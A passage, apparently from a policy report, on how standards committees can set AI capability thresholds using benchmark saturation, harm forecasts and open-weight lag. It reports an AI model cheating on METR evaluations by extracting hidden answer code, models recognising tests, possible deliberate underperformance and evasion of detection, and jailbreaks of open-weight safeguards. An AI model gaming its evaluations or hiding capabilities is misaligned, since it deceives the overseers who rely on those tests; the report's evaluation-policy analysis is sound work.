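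SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, stopped being informative before its scores reached the maximum. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability.

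The audit implies that at least 82 of the 500 problems were flawed, which lowers the estimated ceiling to about 84%. Epoch AI had earlier cited an error rate of 5% to 10%, which would put the ceiling at 90% to 95%, and doubted that flawed problems had kept scores near 80%. The many models it had run had together solved 87% of the problems. That is slightly more than the audit's ceiling seems to allow, but a model that has memorized the original solution can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions.

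These three tests lasted far less time than many others. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 42.9% of benchmarks under two years old and 54.5% of those over five, a difference that was not statistically significant. A committee therefore shouldn't use the average age of existing benchmarks to forecast how long a new one will remain informative.

### METR's measurement ceiling

METR's time horizon tasks became less informative for a different reason. Few of them take a person longer than 16 hours and, as METR notes, none takes longer than 30. The January 2026 version more than doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or longer, but within weeks METR (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. By May, a model had reached the 16-hour limit of reliable measurement.

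This was predictable. In January, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. Reaching 16 hours required 1.6 more doublings, which would take about seven months at METR's doubling time of 131 days. Counting from the model's release, that gives June 2026.

As models come close to completing the longest tasks, the estimates depend increasingly on how analysts treat the data. METR found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success cut it to nine hours, even though this improved the model's record. A few failures on easy tasks had made the original curve slope more gently, which lengthened the estimated horizon.

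Cheating had a larger effect in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same harness.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
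|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

With a threshold of 40 hours, whether Sol needed extra safeguards would have depended on the scoring rule. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. A standard that uses such a test must state how to score cheating and what assessors should do when the choice of scoring rule changes the result.

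### Failures that a trend does not reveal

A rising score curve doesn't show whether models are becoming more capable or have memorised the questions. Keeping the questions private makes memorisation less likely, but it doesn't stop models from improving. Akhtar and colleagues found no less saturation among private benchmarks than among public ones, though only four of the 60 benchmarks they studied were private.

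Weak elicitation can also make scores too low. METR first tries software and settings on a separate set of tasks, and later checks whether the model had enough computing budget. A full evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Assessors also have to distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that refuses to, as the Frontier Model Forum advises, because an attacker may find a way round the refusal.

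Changing the harness alone can move a model's score across a threshold. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with another of the foundation's harnesses, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model keeps available. The standard harness is better for comparing models, but the higher score may matter more for judging danger, since attackers will use whatever software works best.

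A model that recognises a test could behave differently than it would in use, or deliberately underperform. METR observed that Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment. Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, which reassured METR about OpenAI's ability to detect worse problems. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A low score from a model that recognises tests is therefore weak evidence of safety. A committee could ask forecasters how likely it is that, by the date the standard applies, removing clues that they are being tested will raise leading models' scores by more than ten points.

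### What to write into the standard

Few tests are likely to remain informative for as long as it takes to write a standard, so the standard's main text should specify the property to measure and the qualities an acceptable test must have. For a cyber threshold, the property might be the ability to take over a defended company network without human help. The choice of test can then change without a new vote on the standard.

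A test needs headroom, the distance between current scores and the ceiling. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that leading models initially score between 0.1% and 10%. FrontierMath Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 both met that condition, so a low starting score does not guarantee that a test will remain informative for long. A better requirement would be a forecast that gives the test at least a 90% chance of remaining unsaturated until the next scheduled review.

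The test also needs enough questions. For a score of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about plus or minus 12 points with 43 questions and 3.5 points with 500. The standard should require an independent check for faulty questions, because they affect the highest achievable score. It should also require that the harness, like the other test conditions, stay the same.

Test developers should keep some questions in reserve. If models do much better on the questions already in use than on equally difficult reserve questions, memorisation is a likely cause. Reserve questions can also replace any that leak, though they won't keep a test informative once it has become too easy.

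Finally, the standard needs a retirement rule. San Joaquin and colleagues list seven grounds for retiring a benchmark, including saturation, contamination, labelling errors and tasks that no longer matter. They propose that the responsible body assess the benchmark, publish its reasons and notify users, with a right of appeal. Some faults call only for a corrected version. They leave the numerical limits open, so a committee would have to set its own, for example:

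The maintaining body reviews the test every six months. It replaces the test if the best score is within five points of the estimated ceiling, or has more than a 10% chance of coming that close before the next review. It corrects or replaces the test if more than 5% of questions are faulty, or if scores on reserve questions are lower than scores on the rest of the test by more than chance can explain.

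The body should run the old and new tests on the same models, including older ones, so it can convert the threshold from one to the other. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, had to change its data source in November 2026 because a new version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index re-scored only the newest models. The chart could no longer show progress since 2023.

### The case for naming a test

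A named test makes results comparable and gives an authority something definite to enforce. If a standard describes a property without naming a test, two companies can choose different tests and reach opposite conclusions about equally capable models. Companies also have little reason to abandon a benchmark that makes their models look good, as San Joaquin and colleagues point out. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez, 2025), a report from the European Commission's research service, argues that classifying general-purpose models accurately depends on robust, standardised safety benchmarks.

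These are good reasons for every company to use the same test at any given time, but the test can still change during the life of the standard. The standard could describe the property and have a public body name the current test, its version and the date from which it applies. San Joaquin and colleagues see a similar role for the EU's AI Office, which could publish lists of benchmarks that companies should no longer use. Because a harder or easier test changes which companies must comply, such a body would have considerable power and would need to publish its reasons and hear appeals.

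If no body has the staff or authority to do this, the committee should name a test in the standard and set the test's expiry date at an early quantile of the saturation forecast. The invented test above would expire in about 11 months, years before a European standard could be published, so the committee would know immediately that it needed a harder test.

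## Forecasting harm: from capability to probability and severity

A committee that sets a capability threshold at a test score of 80% assumes that serious harm becomes likely enough at that score to justify extra safeguards. To check this assumption, it needs a forecast of how the probability and severity of harm rise with the score.

### From an acceptable risk to a capability threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend starting with the risk when setting thresholds, as other industries already do. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. An AI equivalent might limit how much a model may raise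 the probability that criminals cause a stated amount of damage.

Companies could estimate the risk of each new model and compare it directly with such a limit. Koessler and colleagues think that AI risk estimates are too unreliable to decide the matter alone. They prefer an indirect route:

1. A regulator or company sets the risk threshold.
2. Analysts build a risk model, which maps the pathways from a capability to harm.
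3. They find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold without more safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold.

Developers then only have to test for the capability, which is easier than estimating risk for every release. Koessler and colleagues still want the risk threshold to inform the choice of capability threshold, but not determine it.

A risk threshold puts different dangers on the same scale, such as expected deaths or dollar losses, so a committee can check whether its cyber threshold allows far more risk than its biology threshold. Fixing the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing a bad result, that the risk was acceptable. Risk thresholds also account for likelihood. Companies have tended to ask only whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, which can make a threshold too strict, because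 attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences.

The approach also has drawbacks. A company that must stay below a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Someone must also decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much safeguards may cost, and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. Forecasters can't settle those questions, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to do so.

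### Building a risk model

The research organisation SaferAI has published the most detailed procedure for the second step in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). Analysts first choose scenarios, each defined by a type of attacker, target and attack. For cyberattacks, standard lists of attackers, targets and attacks give 560 combinations, so the analysts keep a small set that past incidents make plausible and in which AI is likely to help the attacker.

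They then split each scenario into factors that an expert can estimate. Expected annual harm is

N × A × p1 × p2 × … × pk × D,

where N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, p1 to pk are the probabilities of completing each step, and D is the damage from a successful attack. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, which is why the analysts can multiply them. If attackers can try two independent routes past the same obstacle, with success rates p and q, the probability for that step is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

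The analysts estimate each factor twice, once without AI and once with it. They base the estimate without AI on past incidents and expert review. For the estimate with AI, they ask experts what the factor would be if attackers had a model that could solve test tasks up to a stated difficulty.

The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
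| Criminal groups attempting this attack | 20 | 24 | × 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 5 | 10 | × 2 |
| Success at step 1 | 20% | 30% | × 1.5 |
| Success at step 2 | 25% | 40% | × 1.6 |
| Success at step 3 | 40% | 50% | × 1.25 |
| Damage per successful attack | $5 million | $5 million | × 1 |
| **Expected annual harm** | **$10 million** | **$72 million** | **× 7.2** |

Expected harm rises more than sevenfold, although no factor more than doubles. A committee that looked only at a test of step 2 would see a modest improvement. The number of attempts contributes most to the rise, and tests of skill do not measure it. The number of groups depends partly on who can obtain the model, which requires a separate forecast.

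Analysts have to choose how finely to divide a scenario into steps. Narrow steps are easier to match to a test and show where safeguards would help most. But experts who estimate narrow steps separately may each imagine a different method of attack, so that the product of their estimates doesn't correspond to any attack someone would carry out. A detailed model also leaves out routes that the analysts did not think of.

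In one check of their estimates for the case without AI, Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging for cyberattacks, where experts know the past record, though only one expert reviewed the estimates. It is not evidence for the estimates with AI, for which there is little record.

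### How uncertainty compounds

Suppose the 90% interval for each of the six factors in the table runs from half the estimate to double it. To combine these intervals, a computer draws a value for every factor, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and the 90% interval for expected harm runs from about $13 million to $390 million. If the errors all go in the same direction, it runs from about $1 million to $4.6 billion.

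If k factors are each uncertain by a multiple of f in either direction, their product is uncertain by a multiple of f^√k when the errors are independent and f^k when they are perfectly correlated. For six factors, each with a twofold uncertainty, these multiples are about 5.5 and 64. The formulas are only approximate because they treat probabilities as if they could exceed 100%.

Errors are often correlated. If testers fail to bring out everything a model can do, every estimate based on their tests will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that an explicit estimate of this danger would outweigh every other parameter. Their simulation preserves some of the dependence by drawing all the factors in a run from the same expert, so that a pessimist's estimates stay together. It omits other links, such as more groups attempting an attack because it has become more likely to succeed. Murray and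 colleagues also warn that their method probably understates total risk when a few extreme attacks cause most of the damage, and they recommend modelling those attacks separately.

When a harm forecast is uncertain, a risk threshold also has to specify whether it applies to the median, the mean or the probability of exceeding a stated level of harm, because the choice can change whether a model passes. In the independent case, the simulated results average about $123 million, well above the $72 million from multiplying the central estimates, because the high results lie much further from the middle than the low ones. With a limit of $100 million, the model passes on the central estimate but fails on the average, and there is about a 38% chance that expected harm exceeds the limit.

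Uncertainty about expected harm makes the capability threshold uncertain too. Suppose the $72 million estimate is for a model that scores 80% on some test, and expected harm doubles with every 20-point increase in score. If the limit is $50 million, the capability threshold should be about 70%. If true expected harm is twice the estimate at every score, the threshold should be about 50%, and if it is half the estimate, about 90%.

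Models may cross this wide range quickly. Under the earlier assumptions about a test's steepness and the growth of Epoch AI's index, the best score takes about four months to rise from 50% to 70% and another six to reach 90%. A twofold error in the estimated harm would therefore shift the date when safeguards should apply by four to six months. The choice of starting year shifted the forecast from METR's time horizons by more than that. When progress is fast, a committee can use a fairly rough risk estimate, but not one that is wrong by a factor of 5.5, which would put the threshold either near 20% or beyond the top of the test.

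### Asking experts what a test score means

The hardest estimates to justify are those that turn a test score into the probability of a real event. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which SaferAI tried this for one step of a cyberattack. In that step, a criminal group develops malware and deploys it against a large company. Other forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

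The pilot used Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles with recorded times for the fastest human team on each. The researchers selected five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, they asked experts to estimate the group's chance of success if it had a model that could solve that puzzle but none harder. The experts made individual estimates, then discussed and revised them.

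They estimated that the models of the time raised the probability of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The second estimate is now more relevant because the best Cybench score reached 82% by the end of 2025.

The width of that range reflects a disagreement about what the test measures. The experts worked in two groups. On the fourth puzzle, the three who answered in one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, while the two who answered in the other both gave 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a great deal from such a model. The second thought that puzzles are tidy and isolated while real operations are messy, so a model that solves puzzles would add little. A trial that measured how much a model helps people do the real task could bring the two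 groups closer, but more precise scores on Cybench would not.

The pilot is more useful for demonstrating a method than for its numbers. Only seven experts answered all the questions, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood them. Participants had 15 minutes per puzzle and saw the puzzles in order of difficulty, which some felt had raised their estimates. They also disagreed about whether "can solve" meant once or consistently, and the same ambiguity could easily occur in a standard.

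SaferAI and its co-authors then extended the method to nine complete attack scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The best models of the time increased estimated harm in seven of the nine, and models that had mastered the two tests used, Cybench and BountyBench, would increase it considerably further. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI. Across the scenarios, more attackers, more attempts, higher success rates and greater damage all contributed to the increase, so a threshold based on skill alone would miss part of the risk.

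Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios. A single scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts. They tended to give lower figures for quantities such as the number of attempts, and they were less uncertain than people, especially about highly capable AI. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The comparisons between scenarios are more useful to a committee, though they also rest largely on the simulated experts.

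### Updating a risk estimate with new evidence

Past attacks can become a poor guide to the factors in a risk model. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, describe two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. In the second, reported that November, AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a state-sponsored espionage campaign. An analyst who assumed that only skilled groups attempt complex attacks would have underestimated the number of attackers.

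Jackson and colleagues also reviewed AI companies' published cyber thresholds. They found that most were not based on a specific account of who would attack whom and how, and that governments' thresholds were vague. They argue that thresholds should be quantitative, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one.

The proposed tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each depends on the variables that feed into it. SaferAI uses the same kind of structure. The advantage of a Bayesian network for a standard is that different kinds of evidence, such as test scores, expert judgement and incident reports, can all update the same estimate.

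Take an invented case with one link. Analysts think there is a 20% chance that a model substantially helps unskilled attackers. They run a trial that would give a positive result 80% of the time if the model does help and 20% of the time if it doesn't. After a positive result, the probability that it helps is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%.

The network then uses the new figure to update the number of attackers and the expected harm. Someone who disagrees with the conclusion has to say which input is wrong, perhaps the 20% false-positive rate. Jackson and colleagues use phishing to show how a general worry about AI breaks down into measurable variables. They offer this as a way to develop thresholds and do not propose a definitive one.

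### The biorisk forecasts

Biology has far fewer past attacks to learn from, so forecasts depend even more on judgement. The largest study of expert opinion, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), 2025), surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate.

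Participants estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then gave conditional forecasts for thirteen possible AI capabilities and for several safeguards. The table shows the median expert's answers to the main questions.

| Condition | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on VCT, the test of laboratory knowledge | 1.5% |
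| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar. Under the safeguards in the last row, AI companies would keep their most capable models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), and suppliers of synthetic DNA and similar material would have to screen customers and orders. Together these measures removed about 90% of the added risk in the influenza scenario. The institute's summary gives no figure for how much they would reduce the 1.5% in the VCT scenario, so a committee shouldn't combine the two rows.

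Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. These forecasts were more than five years too late for a capability that the participants expected to multiply the risk by five. A committee that relied on them would have scheduled its safeguards for the early 2030s.

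After models had reached the VCT result, FRI asked a different group of 77 forecasters and experts almost the same question, adding outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3% a year, not the 1.5% in the earlier conditional forecast. The samples differ, so this does not prove that anyone changed their mind. But it is a reason not to treat a conditional forecast as a rule that takes effect automatically once the condition is met. If models reach a test result years early, experts may reasonably conclude that the test was easier than they thought, or less closely related to real danger. A committee should ask them again at that point.

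### A trial with novices

The later survey accompanied an experiment that was closer to real laboratory work than any written test. In a randomised trial published in 2026, the nonprofit Active Site had 153 novices attempt laboratory tasks over eight weeks. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use several language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed. The main measure was the share of participants who completed three core tasks involved in reconstructing a virus.

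*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the outcome with the median predictions of FRI's participants.

| | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (30) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (17) | 30% | 40% |
| All participants (77) | 12% | 27% |
| **Result of the trial** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The difference between the two arms of the trial was not statistically significant. FRI's earlier panel had underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a written test, whereas this one greatly overestimated its effect in a laboratory. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although the groups were small and the differences between them could be due to chance.

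The trial had too few successes to rule out an effect from language models. Its percentages correspond to about four successes among 77 people and five among 76. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have nearly tripled the success rate or greatly reduced it. The trial does make a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026 or about people who already have laboratory training.

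After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Participants also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial with newer models found higher success rates. If 5% of novices with AI succeeded, the median was 0.3%. If 25% succeeded with AI and only 5% with the internet alone, it was 0.7%, and at 50% with AI it was 1.3%.

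With these answers, a committee can apply Koessler and colleagues' method to real forecasts. If it would accept a risk of at most 0.5% a year, a straight line between the first two points would put the capability threshold at a success rate of about 15%. The participants' median forecasts were below that threshold, at 7% for a trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Given how early models matched the virologists on VCT, a committee would be unwise to rely on these forecasts without repeating the trial.

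### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They argued that a sound estimate needs either a record of similar events or a well-tested theory of how the event comes about. Extinction from AI has neither, so they regard the estimates as only forecasters' judgement and think a government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on that basis. In their view, a forecaster's good record on ordinary questions adds little support, because scoring hardly distinguishes forecasters who overstate rare risks from those who get them right.

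Their argument concerned extinction, but much of it applies to an AI-assisted epidemic. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual risk at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. The chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97% under the first forecast and 86% under the second, so a decade without one would do little to show which forecaster is right. In FRI's later survey, a quarter of participants put the risk at or below 0.005% and a quarter at or above 1%, a 200-fold difference. The studies that forecasters draw on are also weak. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the research, found it to be at an early stage, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency.

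The objection is strong against a rule that automatically blocks a model when its estimated risk is 0.6% and the limit is 0.5%. It is weaker against the indirect route, because a committee that rejects risk estimates still has to set a capability threshold. Wherever the committee sets it, it accepts some level of risk, and outsiders can't challenge that level if nobody has written it down. Committees can also use the estimates in ways that require less accuracy.

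One approach is to rely on relative estimates. In the invented cyber example, if the damage per attack were $50 million, expected harm would be ten times as large in both columns, but AI would still multiply it by 7.2. Experts who disagree about the baseline can therefore agree on which capability adds the most risk or which safeguard removes the most. But a ratio can't show whether the total risk is acceptable, and it can also be wrong. The median predictions for the novice trial implied that language models would more than double the success rate, but the models did not raise it.

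Sensitivity analysis identifies which inputs matter by varying one at a time across its plausible range and checking whether the decision changes. If one factor in the cyber example is uncertain fivefold and each of the other five is uncertain twofold, the first contributes more uncertainty than the others combined. In SaferAI's panel of cybersecurity experts, estimates of quantities such as attempts and damage varied much more than estimates of probabilities. A committee with money for one study might therefore learn more by counting attacks than by commissioning another test of skill.

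The committee can also check whether its choice holds across a range of risk estimates. In FRI's influenza scenario, safeguards cut the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points. For an epidemic with 100,000 deaths, the smallest the question covers, that is 850 expected deaths avoided each year, or 85 if the experts overstated the risk tenfold. A safeguard that is worth its cost at 85 deaths avoided a year is worth adopting under either estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, so they and the forecasters could agree on such a safeguard. If a safeguard is worthwhile at 850 deaths but not at 85, the forecast can't decide the question, and the committee has to decide openly how much it is willing to pay for caution.

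## Forecasting deployment: who will have the capability, and how widely

The harm a capability does depends partly on who can use it, which a test score does not measure. Suppose one user in 100,000 wants to commit a crime. A model offered to ten million customers would then reach about 100 such users, while a model restricted to a few hundred vetted security staff would probably reach none. Tools and permissions that let a model act on other people's systems add to the danger. Publishing a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, also adds to the danger because anyone can then run and alter a copy without the developer's knowledge.

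These differences can move a capability threshold a long way. In the earlier cyber example, expected harm doubled with every 20-point rise in a test score, and a limit of $50 million a year put the threshold at about 70%. If a wider release multiplies the number of attacks by E, and the new attackers are as successful as the old ones, the threshold has to fall by

20 × log2(E)

points to keep expected harm the same. Twice as many attacks would lower it to 50%, and four times as many to 30%. A committee could therefore write separate thresholds for limited access, general access and open weights.

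### How far open-weight models lag

Developers of closed models keep the weights private and control access. The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching the same level.

Epoch AI calculated how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day, found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better on Epoch's capabilities index, and counted the days since. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher than the closed model's. The average gap in scores also suggests a longer lag, since it was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

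Several groups have measured how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier on cyber tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses both short tasks and simulated company networks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) uses a cyber version of Epoch AI's index. A study by the research firm Lyptus, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, uses time horizons. For general capability, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figure.

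| Measured by | Compared on | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, early 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Raschka | General index, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cyber index | 6–7 months |
| Lyptus | 291 offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |

A model that lags only slightly in general capability may lag much further in a dangerous field. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general index when it came out. But The Decoder reported that it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks in a joint test by AISI and CAISI, as NIST's AI centre was then called.

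The lag also grows each day until the next open release, then drops. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. A committee that wants to know when a capability will become public should therefore ask for the lag at release.

Extrapolating the lag has already failed once. In June 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* fitted a line to the shrinking lag on one general index and found that the line reached zero on that date. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. When that date came, Raschka's figure, from a different index by the same company, was about three months. The flat average was closer to this figure than the trend line was, though about two months too long.

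The lag could also widen. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate of up to nine months if chip controls and measures against distillation slow Chinese developers. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber through most of 2025. The lag has narrowed recently, but AISI warns that this does not show whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. A committee planning defences should use the short end of the range, because open weights would disrupt its plan more by arriving earlier than expected than by arriving later.

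### What four to seven months leaves for safeguards

Some safeguards work only while the developer controls access to the model. AISI lists monitoring, blocking dangerous requests with classifiers, banning individual users and withdrawing the model. Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training.

Suppose a closed model crosses a cyber threshold in month 0, and an open-weight model with comparable capability is released between month 4 and month 7. The table shows how long access controls can limit who uses the capability before anyone can download it.

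| Controls in place from | Open weights in month 4 | Open weights in month 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 4 months | 7 months |
| Month 3 | 1 month | 4 months |
| Month 6 | None | 1 month |
| Month 10 | None | None |

The developers in the earlier example needed ten months to install safeguards. If they began when their model crossed the threshold, open-weight models with the same capability would arrive three to six months before they finished. Access controls would still keep attackers away from newer and stronger closed models, but would no longer keep them from the capability the threshold was set for.

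The published lags are measured from a model's public release. A developer that tests a model internally for two months before releasing it therefore has six to nine months between the model crossing the capability threshold and the capability spreading more widely, provided the developer also controls access within the company.

A recent case followed roughly this timetable. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. On 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models of similar capability had arrived. In its simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's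 developer. Barry's estimate would put GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of about February or March, slightly before Mythos Preview, so defenders may have had a little longer than the five months from April to September.

After defenders find a vulnerability, they still have to fix it and deliver the fix to users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

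A committee therefore needs forecasts of two dates. Access controls have to be ready by the crossing date, X. Measures that work whoever runs the model, such as faster software updates or screening of DNA orders, have to be ready by X + L, where L is the lag until comparable open weights are available. In the earlier example, the standard could not take effect before month 30, and the chance of a crossing by then was 64%. With a lag of four to seven months, the chance that comparable open weights would also be available by then is between 47% and 55%, so a standard that relied only on access controls would have about an even chance of being obsolete when it took effect.

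Restricting open weights also has drawbacks, because users can host open models privately and adapt them, and researchers can study them in ways that closed models don't allow. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the model-hosting company Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The article also reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed models but so far no open ones. A committee that followed this approach would leave out open models, which developers can't recall once they are released.

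### The price of a fixed capability

As a capability gets cheaper, more people can afford it and each attacker can make more attempts. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year. They chose the slowest available estimate, partly because some price cuts reflect competition between sellers. At that rate, the $1,000 Firefox exploit would cost about $110 after one year.

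Comparing models by price per token can lead to a different conclusion than comparing them by price per task. AISI compared two open-weight models with closed models of similar ability on short cyber tasks, using advertised prices.

| | Run of 100 million tokens | Average task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (closed) | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 (open) | $46 | $6.12 |
| **Ratio** | **1.8** | **2.5** |
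| Opus 4.5 (closed) | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | $1.19 | $0.28 |
| **Ratio** | **71** | **45** |

The price per token understates the saving from GLM-5.2 and overstates the saving from DeepSeek V4-Pro, probably because the models use different numbers of tokens for the same task. Neither comparison is enough to establish a trend. GLM-5.2 came out four months after Opus 4.6, so its per-task saving is equivalent to a 15-fold fall in cost per task over a year. The same calculation for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months after Opus 4.5, gives a 9,000-fold fall. Most of that difference must come from how the two companies set prices.

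Attackers may also spend their savings on more tokens. In the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3-Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. If the price per token falls ninefold and attackers use five times as many tokens, each attempt costs a little over half as much as before, and the model can do much longer tasks.

The computing budget for a test should take forecast prices into account. If prices fall ninefold a year, the sum that buys one attempt today will buy 81 in two years. A test limited to what today's budget buys would understate what attackers can do by the time the standard applies. The committee should ask forecasters how much it will cost to complete a named task at a stated success rate when the standard applies, and let assessors use as much computing as an attacker could afford then.

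Price may stop being an obstacle to obtaining some capabilities. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the leading models within a year. An attacker who runs such a model doesn't need an account with any provider.

### Adoption by firms and users

Adoption affects how many people a faulty or misused model can harm, and whether a threshold based on number of users would cover the right models. Estimates depend on whom the survey asks. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) found that the share of US firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024. In August 2024, 39% of working-age American adults used generative AI, according to *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). Many people use a chatbot at home, or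 at work without their employer counting it as part of production. A committee worried about fraud against individuals needs a survey of individuals, while one worried about the failure of business systems needs a survey of firms.

Analysts usually forecast adoption with the same kind of S-curve that describes benchmark scores, but early data barely constrain the curve's ceiling. The table compares curves with three different ceilings, all of which fit the two figures for US firms exactly.

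| Share of firms that will ever adopt | Forecast for September 2024 | February 2025 | February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
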